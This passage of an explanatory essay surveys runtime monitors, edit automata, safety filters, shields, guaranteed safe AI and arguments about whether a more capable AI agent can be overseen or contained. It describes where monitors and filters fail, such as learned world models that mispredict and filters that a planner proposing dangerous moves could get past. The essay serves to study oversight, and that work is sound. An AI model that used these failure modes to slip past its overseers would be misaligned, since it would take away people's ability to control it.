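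Some rules also depend on judgement. A monitor can add up transfers exactly, but in Ray's example only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. The guarantee then holds only as long as the judge's answers are correct.

The monitor must also observe every relevant step. Suppose the log shows that the agent read a file but not which one. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a monitor for such cases. It keeps a set of all the system states that fit its observations, and treats a property as known only if it holds in all of them. The monitor needs a model of the system to work out this set. Without one, it would have to treat every read as a possible read of a secret file. A monitor that misses some steps may therefore need a model that it could do without if it observed them all.

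Finally, the monitor must be able to stop the program in time, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider gives the example of a rule against waiting more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program is enough.

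### Editing and delaying steps

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also insert steps of their own or suppress a step without halting the program. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor that must decide on each step immediately can't enforce this rule. If it lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment back until the agent confirms, then releasing the payment and confirmation together.

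The extra power in this example comes from delaying steps. Ray finds that letting a monitor immediately replace one step with another does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Delay helps only if everything else can continue without the delayed step. If the confirmation is a receipt that the bank issues after a payment, a monitor that holds each payment until its receipt arrives will block every payment. The monitor's designer has to understand the environment to know which steps can wait.

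### What knowledge of the program adds

Schneider left open how much a monitor would gain from information about a program's future steps or alternative runs. Research on *monitorability* partly answers this, though it concerns reaching a verdict on a run rather than intervening in it. A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, the run could still reach a point after which either every continuation obeys the rule or every continuation breaks it.

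In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç (2020) consider the rule that every request is followed by an acknowledgement. If the program might do anything, this rule is unmonitorable, because after any finite record it will hold if only acknowledgements follow and fail if only requests follow.

Now suppose the monitor's designer knows one fact about the program: if it makes a second request while the first is unanswered, no acknowledgement will ever come again. The rule is then monitorable, because two requests in a row prove that the program has broken it. Even so, the monitor never reaches a verdict if the program makes one request and then neither makes another nor receives an acknowledgement, although this also breaks the rule.

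Extra knowledge about an agent can also make a rule unmonitorable. In a version of Henzinger and Saraç's example, the rule is that an agent never deletes anything and eventually does nothing but wait. If the agent might do anything, the rule is monitorable, because a deletion could happen at any time and would show that the rule was broken. If we know that the agent never deletes anything, no finite record can show whether it follows the rule. This is a quirk of the definition and not a reason to prefer ignorance, because knowledge only rules out some of the ways the record could continue, so any verdict that was already justified remains so.

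Enforcing other rules requires much more knowledge of the program. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes black-box monitors, which ignore how the program works; gray-box monitors, which use an approximate model of it; and white-box monitors, which use exact information about what it can do. The paper's main example is a privacy rule that a program must not collect data it doesn't use.

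A program that receives two whole numbers and always returns the first breaks the rule, because it doesn't need the second. A black-box monitor might observe that it returns 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, 2). This doesn't prove a violation, because changing the second number from 1 to 2 might matter when the first number is different. Since there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of runs could rule this out. A gray-box monitor, which has access to the code, can determine after these two runs that the change never matters. In practice, gray-box monitors sometimes give no verdict, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether such a change matters.

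Applied to an AI agent, the same rule would let it request customer data only if the data can affect its decisions. A log of the agent's requests and decisions can't prove a violation, because it doesn't show how the agent would have decided with different data. To know that, the overseer would need a model of the agent. Testing a copy of the agent on altered data could provide evidence, but not proof.

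### When stopping is dangerous

Schneider's theorem assumes that a program can stop at any moment without breaking the rule being enforced. That is false for an agent moving customer records between two servers if it must complete every move it begins. This requirement is not a safety property, so no monitor can enforce it by halting the agent.

Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same weakness. A security automaton can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, give the example of a program that must respond to a failure by undoing its earlier actions in reverse order. A monitor that can block every kind of step can enforce the order, but a program that stops halfway through the undoing still counts as obeying the rule.

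One remedy is to hold back the steps of the move until all of them are ready and then release them together, as an edit automaton could. Another is an overseer that can act on its own. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes a proxy for industrial controllers that can itself send commands to the machinery when the controller doesn't give a correct one in time. A similar overseer for the records would have to know how to complete or reverse the move from any point where it might take over. That requirement is demanding, but it calls for knowledge of the servers and the records, not of the agent.

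### When harm is inevitable before it is visible

Suppose an agent may spend at most $1,000 in total, and it signs a contract that costs $400 a month for at least three months. Signing is free, but the supplier's charges then bring the total to $400, $800 and $1,200. A monitor that only compares the total with the limit detects no problem until the third charge. It can't block that charge because the supplier makes it, so it would have had to stop the agent from signing the contract.

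Basin and colleagues work out which rules are enforceable in such situations. They divide steps into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, such as the ticks of a clock. They also specify which runs are possible at all. A monitor can then enforce a rule by halting the program, without ever halting a run that obeys the rule, if and only if three conditions hold:

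- Every possible run that breaks the rule passes through a controllable step after which no possible continuation obeys it.
- An algorithm can decide whether a given record is the beginning of some possible run that obeys the rule.
- The empty record obeys the rule.

For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure. Only a login would break this rule, and the monitor can block logins, even though it can't prevent failures or stop the clock. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because that rule is broken when time passes without a delivery, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

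In the contract example, whether the rule is enforceable depends on what the designer knows about possible runs. If the designer knows the terms of the contract, every possible run after the signature goes over the limit, so the monitor has to block the signature. If the designer doesn't know the terms, the charges might never come, and the rule is not enforceable in this sense.

A monitor must look ahead exactly when a step it can't block could turn a record that obeys the rule into one that breaks it. If no such step exists, the monitor can wait until the agent attempts a violation and block it then. Otherwise it has to act earlier and choose which steps to block based on what might follow them.

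The designer may be able to do all the looking ahead before the agent runs. A simple automaton could enforce a rule against signing any contract with a minimum term, which would protect the budget. But the rule would also block useful contracts. To allow the affordable ones, the overseer has to calculate each contract's future charges while the agent is running.

The overseer only has to forecast the steps it can't block, which in the contract example are the supplier's charges. It doesn't have to predict which contracts the agent will try to sign, because it can check each one when the agent proposes it.

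Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, apply this approach to a car's cruise control, which they assume may be faulty. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Because its deceleration is limited, the overseer has to act before the gap shrinks to 10 metres. It uses equations for the car's speed and the gap to predict when the car will cross a limit. In one example, where the controller's commands would bring the car too close, the overseer suppresses a command to accelerate at 9 seconds, when the gap is still 79 metres. About 1.7 seconds later, it inserts a command to slow down. The overseer models the motion of the cars but not how the controller chooses its commands.

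An overseer may have to predict the agent's behavior when a rule requires the agent to do something by a deadline. For example, to decide whether to accept a request for delivery within three time units, the overseer has to know whether the agent will deliver in time. It could avoid making this prediction by refusing all such requests or by being able to make the delivery itself.

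## Safety filters that model the environment and not the agent

Control engineers build safety filters for machines that can't simply stop, such as cars and aircraft. The filter monitors an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, a human driver or any other agent whose decisions aren't known to be safe. Because halting this controller would not stop the machine, the filter has a *backup*, a second controller that can bring the machine to safety. The filter lets the untrusted controller act until the last moment when the backup can still succeed.

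Finding that moment requires looking ahead, as with the contract whose later charges broke the budget. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats such delayed harm as the basic problem of safe control. For example, a car that needs 40 metres to stop is going to crash if it is 30 metres from a wall, even though it has not hit anything yet.

### A car that has to stop before a wall

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a stops within a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. Suppose the car is driving straight at a wall 43 metres away, and a filter checks the driver's command every tenth of a second.

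If the driver asks to hold the speed, the car will be 41 metres from the wall at the next check and will still need 40 metres to stop, so the filter passes the command. If the driver asks to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be 40.98 metres away but will need 41.21 metres to stop, so the filter replaces the command with full braking.

The filter's calculation uses the speed, the distance and the brakes. It includes nothing about the driver except which commands are possible, so it works equally well for a racing champion, a drunk driver or a neural network.

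But the filter does depend on its model of the car. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. A filter that assumes dry-road braking starts braking at 40 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The designer could assume 4 m/s² instead, but on a dry road the filter would then intervene 10 metres earlier than necessary.

### The largest controlled-invariant set

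A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set. For the car, one such set contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/10, because full braking never leads out of it. If a controlled-invariant set contains no forbidden state, a filter can keep the system safe forever by passing only actions that keep it in the set. Whenever the filter blocks an action, it will have at least one such action to use instead.

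A system can have many such sets. The states in which the car is parked form one too, but a filter built on that set would never let the car move. The union of any two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, because an action that keeps the system inside one of them also keeps it inside the union. The union of all controlled-invariant sets that avoid the forbidden states is therefore the largest such set.

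A filter built on the largest set is the least restrictive. At any state in a smaller set, it passes every action that a filter built on the smaller set would pass, and perhaps others. No filter can safely pass more. If the system could leave the largest set and still avoid the forbidden states forever, adding the states it went through would produce a larger controlled-invariant set, which is a contradiction.

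### Simplex, reachability, barrier functions and shields

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves the states from which that controller can recover.

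With this design, the filter needs to predict only what the backup will do. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the backup avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. That set is controlled-invariant, but it may not be the largest such set. For example, if the car's backup brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it has to take over at about 67 metres, although harder braking would still work at 40. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three newer designs of this kind by the states in which each does not intervene. According to *Physical AI* (2026), safe switching also requires enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back without constantly switching between controllers.

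*Reachability analysis* calculates the largest set directly. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, negative if the state is forbidden, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows action u. The calculation solves

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from x onwards. The largest controlled-invariant set consists of the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V is d − v²/10, the distance left after full braking. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) notes that even the best grid-based methods can usually handle only about six continuous state variables.

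A filter that waits until V reaches zero and then takes over completely can be unpleasant to drive with. A *control barrier function* h makes the filter act earlier and more gently. The function is at least zero on a safe set, and the filter chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ γ·h(present state)

with γ between 0 and 1. Take h = d − v²/10 and γ = 0.9 for the car. At 60 metres the spare distance is 20 metres, and driving on at 20 m/s uses up 2 metres by the next check, exactly the tenth that the rule allows. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 50 metres, it could lose only 1 metre of spare distance, so the filter would brake at about 2.5 m/s². With γ = 0 the filter passes every action that stays in the set, as the least restrictive filter does.

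Oh and colleagues compared the two styles in a racing simulator with 83 drivers. The gentler filter intervened during more of the driving time (30.3%, against 19.7% for the last-moment filter) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers using it felt more in control. The difference in accidents was not statistically significant.

A *shield* applies the same idea to a system with separate states, often to protect an agent during reinforcement learning. Suppose an AI agent manages up to three copies of the customer records. At each step it can add a copy, wait or delete one, and then a disk failure may destroy one copy. Losing every copy is forbidden. The shield responds as follows.

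| Copies now | Add a copy | Wait | Delete a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Block | Block |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Block |
| 3 (the maximum) | Pass, no effect | Pass | Pass |

When the shield blocks an action, it adds a copy instead. The agent can learn by trial and error without losing the records, whatever it tries.

The designer builds the table by working backwards from the forbidden state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) calls a state potentially unsafe if every action in it might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. Suppose two copies could fail in one step. With one copy, even adding another might leave none, so that state is potentially unsafe. With two or three, the best action might leave one, so those states are potentially unsafe too. No starting point is then safe, and no shield could guarantee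 that the records survive. A shield that relied on a wrong assumption about disks would therefore fail, just as the car's filter fails if its braking figure is wrong.

### What a model of the driver would add

Knowing the driver's habits wouldn't improve the filter much as long as the filter sees each command before the car carries it out. This knowledge matters more if the filter can check only once a second. The driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² for that second, covering 21.5 metres and reaching 23 m/s, from which the car needs another 52.9 metres to stop. The filter therefore has to take over if the car is closer than 74.4 metres.

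Now suppose the filter has a model of the driver that predicts a steady 20 m/s. It needs to allow only 20 metres for the next second and 40 for braking, so it can wait until 60 metres. That would spare a steady driver a needless intervention. But if the driver accelerates at 60 metres, the car will be 14.4 metres short of the distance it needs, so the filter can now fail because its driver model is wrong, even when its figures for the brakes are right.

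The same problem arises for robots that work around people. Oh and colleagues explain that early methods guarded against the worst decisions people could make, which often made the robots too cautious. Later methods, they say, adapt to how people behave. Some methods for sharing control with a person depend on knowing in advance how that person acts, which makes them less reliable for a group of people with different skills and intentions.

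Other agents can also be part of the environment. In the racing study, a filter that assumed rival cars would try to cause a collision would have made overtaking impossible, because a rival could always cause one by swerving sideways. Oh and colleagues instead trained their filter with ordinary simulated rivals, so they could not guarantee that it would prevent every collision. They needed assumptions about the rivals, but not about the driver the filter oversaw.

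### What model-free filters still assume

Oh and colleagues call their filter fully model-free because it uses no equations for the car. It learns a function Q(x, u), the smallest future margin if the driver takes action u in state x and then acts as safely as possible. While running, it only checks that Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x). *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) also evaluates state-action pairs without simulating what follows.

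The knowledge of the car came from 12.8 million training steps in the simulator, where crashes did no harm and the training deliberately put the car into dangerous situations. Oh and colleagues also had to define the safety margin, and they kept the track and car the same and assumed ideal weather and no tyre wear. Any theoretical guarantee depends on the learned function being correct, which they did not try to prove.

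Such a function may capture the 40-metre stopping distance without storing the braking figure it depends on. If the road gets wet, nobody can update the filter by correcting one number. An overseer that stores the value of each decision, but not the probabilities that value depends on, has the same weakness.

Other data-driven filters make different assumptions. The safety certificate in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds for linear dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a set of policies known to satisfy the safety limit by a margin. The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a dynamics model from an initial dataset and trains its filter entirely on simulated runs of that model. With more data, the filter can be less restrictive. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement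 Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), methods that learn the dynamics often learn only corrections to a structure the designer already knew.

### Violations that nobody can avoid

A safety filter needs some prior knowledge of the environment. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies the system x′ = a·x + b·u + noise, where the expected next position must stay within limits. If a and b could be any numbers and x is not zero, every choice of u breaks the limits for some a and b. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that a and b lie within known ranges and that the algorithm starts with a safe controller. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can learn the rest and stay safe with a probability that approaches one as the run gets longer.

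A learner with no known safe action has to make mistakes. Xiong and colleagues consider environments with S states, each with a cost that the learner can measure only with noise. A violation is the amount by which a state's cost exceeds a limit. They prove that if a learner's expected regret over T steps is at most T/24 in every environment, then in some environment its expected total violation is at least on the order of √(S·T).

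Leaving out constant factors, 100 states and a million steps give a total of 10,000, or 0.01 per step. After 100 million steps the total is 100,000, but the average has fallen to 0.001. The learner gets safer, but its violations never stop. However, if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, an algorithm by Xiong and colleagues keeps the total below a bound that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

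Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, obtain a finite expected number of unsafe tries for a simpler problem. Each action either never causes damage or causes it with a fixed probability μ, and the learner drops an action the first time it causes damage. On average, it takes 1/μ tries to drop an unsafe action. For three unsafe actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the expected total is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 tries, with at most one damaging event per action. Three damaging events may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into walls, but not when one event destroys the only copy of the records.

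A safe way to do nothing helps a learner, but doesn't guarantee that it will perform well. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), a learner can abstain, which is always worth 0, or follow an existing policy, which is worth at most 1 but may be disastrous. The policy is known to be beneficial on one familiar input, and similar inputs have similar results. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a learner that follows the policy on its first input without checking how unfamiliar it is can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero. Abstaining doesn't reveal what the policy would have done, so the learner can't find out whether it is missing a benefit or avoiding a disaster.

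Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm follows the policy only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and its average regret shrinks to zero when the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Similarly, an overseer that can stop its agent without penalty can let the agent do new kinds of work only if it has some reason to expect results like those it has already seen.

### Filters built on learned world models

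Many systems, such as a robot arm that pours liquid and sees through a camera, have no simple equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) ran reachability analysis inside a learned world model. A neural network compressed each observation into a *latent*, a list of 544 numbers, and the model predicted how an action would change that list. Such a filter can work with any task controller, but its safety judgements depend on the futures the world model predicts. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data did not cover.

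Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, reproduced the braking problem with a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Earlier filters let the car collide with an obstacle. One of them treated disagreement among several learned predictors as a warning sign, but the predictors agreed and were all wrong.

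Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the sensors show a moment later. When the two differ more, it evaluates the action against the worst case in a wider range of possible states. They tested filters in 480 hardware runs in which a robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the filters outdated camera images, the best earlier filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs did.

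The paper acknowledges that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. In the example of the car heading towards a wall, if the first sign of a wet road is weak braking at 40 metres, the filter detects its error too late for the car to stop.

A world model can also leave out information the filter needs. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a ball in a maze containing a block that was visible only in the camera images. The same planner proposed all the moves, but three filters used different latents. The first used the planner's latent, the second used the latent of a world model also trained to predict safety, and the third had a separate network trained only to tell safe moves from unsafe ones. They set each filter's threshold to miss about 2% of unsafe moves.

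| Source of the filter's latent | Safe moves refused | Missed dangers caused by the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate network, wall collisions fell to 6% and block collisions to 1%.

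The planner's latent barely encoded the block, so two scenes that differed only in the block's position gave the filter almost identical inputs, although the same move was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that sorts similar situations into groups and makes one decision per group can refuse every unsafe move in the data only if it also refuses every safe move that shares a group with an unsafe one. These made up 96–97% of the safe moves with the planner's latent and 44–46% with the separate network. The filters in the table distinguished between moves more finely than this, so they could refuse fewer safe moves.

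An error rate holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on, and the 2% was measured on random moves. A planner that mostly proposed dangerous moves near the block could get about 15% of them past the first filter. So the designer of such a filter needs to know something about the agent, even if the filter contains no model of it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI in general. The approach has three parts: a mathematical world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect everything outside it, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Developers would have to supply the evidence of safety once a system passed certain levels of risk or capability.

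Critics object that a proof about a model guarantees safety only if the model is accurate. A proof that the car's filter never lets it hit the wall could assume braking of 5 m/s². The proof would remain valid even if the car braked less sharply on a wet road and crashed. A model of how a new drug or a persuasive message affects people would be far less certain than a braking figure. Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm precisely. These objections are strong for an AI system that acts throughout society, but weaker for software, where people have defined the rules that determine what a program does.

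The largest attempt to put the idea into practice has moved in that direction. Dalrymple started the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

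*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million has moved from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, the new director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. An earlier US programme showed that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks, including attacks on a crewed helicopter, and ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs much cheaper.

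The plan still includes filters. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour would be proved safe, much like the Simplex architecture. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The plan also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment, so that people can learn of a mismatch while the system is running.

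## Overseeing an agent the overseer cannot predict

The filter that stops a car before it hits a wall needs no model of how the driver thinks because it has a good model of the car. An overseer of a highly capable AI agent may lack a comparable model, since the agent may understand its environment better than the overseer does and find actions that nobody expected. This worry leads to a general argument that no system can reliably oversee an agent more capable than itself.

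### The capability-gap argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A reliable overseer must contain a model of its agent.
2. No system can contain a full model of a more capable one.
3. Therefore no overseer is reliable if its agent is more capable than it is.

The first premise is not always true. The two-state monitor that stops an agent from sending messages after it has read a secret file enforces this rule on every possible agent without modeling any of them.

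The second premise is true if "more capable" means "having more states" and a full model is a faithful copy. An overseer with 999 states can't copy an agent that cycles through 1,000, because two of the agent's states would have to share one of the overseer's. But an agent can be more capable without being larger. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, argues from skill instead of size. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves, so weaker players can't predict them all.

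A reader of the page replied that a person could predict the moves by working through the program's calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position per second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. Unpredictability therefore depends on limited time. An overseer that can run a copy of the agent's program fast enough, with the same inputs and random numbers, can predict the agent without any skill of its own.

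Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because they would show only that the overseer needs some model and cannot have a full one. A coarse model may be enough. The overseer can merge two of the agent's states if they call for the same verdict now and the states they lead to can also be merged. For example, if an agent cycles through a million states and pays a supplier on every tenth step, a model with ten states can predict every payment. If the payments followed no pattern, the overseer would have to store about a million bits, one for each step, to predict them. An overseer that reads each payment before it goes out needs neither model, because it does not have to predict the payments.

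In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board. This coarse model covers only what the program can affect, not its strategy. A similar model of an AI agent with command-line access is much harder to get right.

### Containment and the halting problem

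In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base a version of the argument on computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input or run forever.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts on any given input. Someone could then write a program Q that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. Q runs forever if P halts, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, Q would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

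Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), which is true if running the agent's program R on input D, the state of the world, would harm people. Their overseer uses this function to decide whether to let R run at all. To prove that no program can calculate Harm in every case, they take any program T with input I and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

Running T is an isolated calculation that harms nobody, so the new program harms people if and only if T halts. A program that calculated Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can fully contain one.

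They also claim that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R in isolation. This claim connects containment with having a full model of the agent, but the proof doesn't use it, and it is false in simple cases. A program that prints one line and stops is harmless, and anyone can see this from its code without running it. Simulation also wouldn't settle the hard cases, because a simulation of a program that runs forever never returns an answer.

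### Restricted designs and blocking at run time

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

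A problem that no algorithm can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment with finding "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can find them for every size, and when they wrote the paper, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state programs would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

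CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is weak for today's agents, which often write and run their own code. Limiting how long they run is more practical. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a verifier could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. But a 40-character message has about 320 bits, so there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

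Melo and colleagues' more useful suggestion is a judge that checks each output while the system runs and replaces any rejected output with an acceptable one. This safety filter needs no model of the system that produced the output. It still needs a definition of acceptable outputs, which they consider the main difficulty. A judge of single outputs may also miss harm that builds up when an agent acts in a loop.

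Blocking at run time works even on the program from the halting proof. The overseer lets T run and blocks the second step if the program reaches it, so the overseer doesn't need to know whether T halts. Real overseers have to recognise harmful steps and block them before harm becomes inevitable. This can be very hard, but Turing's theorem doesn't make it impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make an overseer's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. An overseer that must decide before a program starts can refuse every program that nobody has proved harmless. Its only errors would then be refusals of harmless programs.

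In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility results to agents that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every modification carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of a system that keeps changing. An overseer could then apply the same conservative rule and reject any change without a valid proof. It would lose some good changes but would not have to predict the new version's actions.

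### What past behaviour reveals

An overseer without access to an agent's code may still have long records of what the agent did. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an overseer can use such records to predict the agent's decisions in new conditions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its world model. They also assume that it is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where observers recorded its behaviour.

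In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A always works and B works half the time. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at that level. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect A to work in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B in 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, observers can't tell which treatment it will choose.

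The result depends on how familiar the new condition is. In the second row below, only the share of patients already at that level changes.

| Share already at that level | Expected success of A | Expected success of B | Can observers rule out B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40–100% | 20–80% | No |
| 90% | 90–100% | 45–55% | Yes |

With these success rates, observers can rule out B once the share is above two-thirds. Records from several environments can narrow the ranges further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much data they have.

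The observers must also know something about the agent's goal. In the original example, A might be worse than B by up to 40 percentage points in the AI's estimation. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who really are, the guaranteed limit widens to 64 points. If nothing connects the AI's notion with real health, the observers can't infer any limit on its preferences from its past behaviour.

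These results are a serious problem for an overseer that must decide from old records whether to approve the AI for use in a new hospital. They matter less for an overseer that can judge each prescription on medical grounds before the patient receives it.

### Extracting a world model or a target

The extraction theorem shows that an outsider can calculate an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. Richens and colleagues propose using this for safety, because many plans for safe AI require an accurate model of the environment, and people may not be able to build one for the environments where capable agents work. An overseer could instead extract the model from the agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The guaranteed accuracy of the extracted model increases as agents get better at long tasks, which is also when oversight becomes more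 important.

The theorem's limits apply here too. It requires an agent that observes the whole state and does well on unusual goals, and it guarantees little about rare events. The method is also hard to scale because it estimates a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and so about 10¹⁸ probabilities for each action. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work.

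The extracted model describes the environment, not the agent's goals. In a variant of the theorem, if the agent acts consistently with its own world model, the same method recovers that model even where it is wrong. An overseer could then look for mistaken beliefs that might lead the agent to cause harm.

Another proposal is to read the agent's target from its internal workings. An agent has to use some information about its target to select actions that lead to it, and it does so before the outcome occurs. In a simple thermostat program, this information might be a stored target temperature. In an agent that plans ahead, it would be in the part that rates predicted outcomes. An overseer with good enough *interpretability* tools, which translate a neural network's internal activity into terms people understand, could find the information and stop the agent in time.

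But the information doesn't have to be in one place. A thermostat that switches on below 64°F and off above 66°F stores no target of 65°F, and a large table of actions can steer towards an outcome that no entry specifies. Supporters of the proposal expect a neural network's target will probably be extremely hard to find. If they do find it, the overseer still has to judge whether the target is acceptable, but won't need a full model of the agent.

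### Predicting the result but not the moves

An observer who knows a capable agent's goal can predict the final outcome better than the next action. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by comparing Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities.

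The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both players but expects very different results from the game. If the observer always gives a 50% chance to the move Deep Blue would choose, RandomBlue would match Deep Blue for 40 moves in a row only about once in a trillion games. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer overlooked, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

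Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* applies this to the decision to run an agent. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. They had a coarse model of the program's goal and skill.

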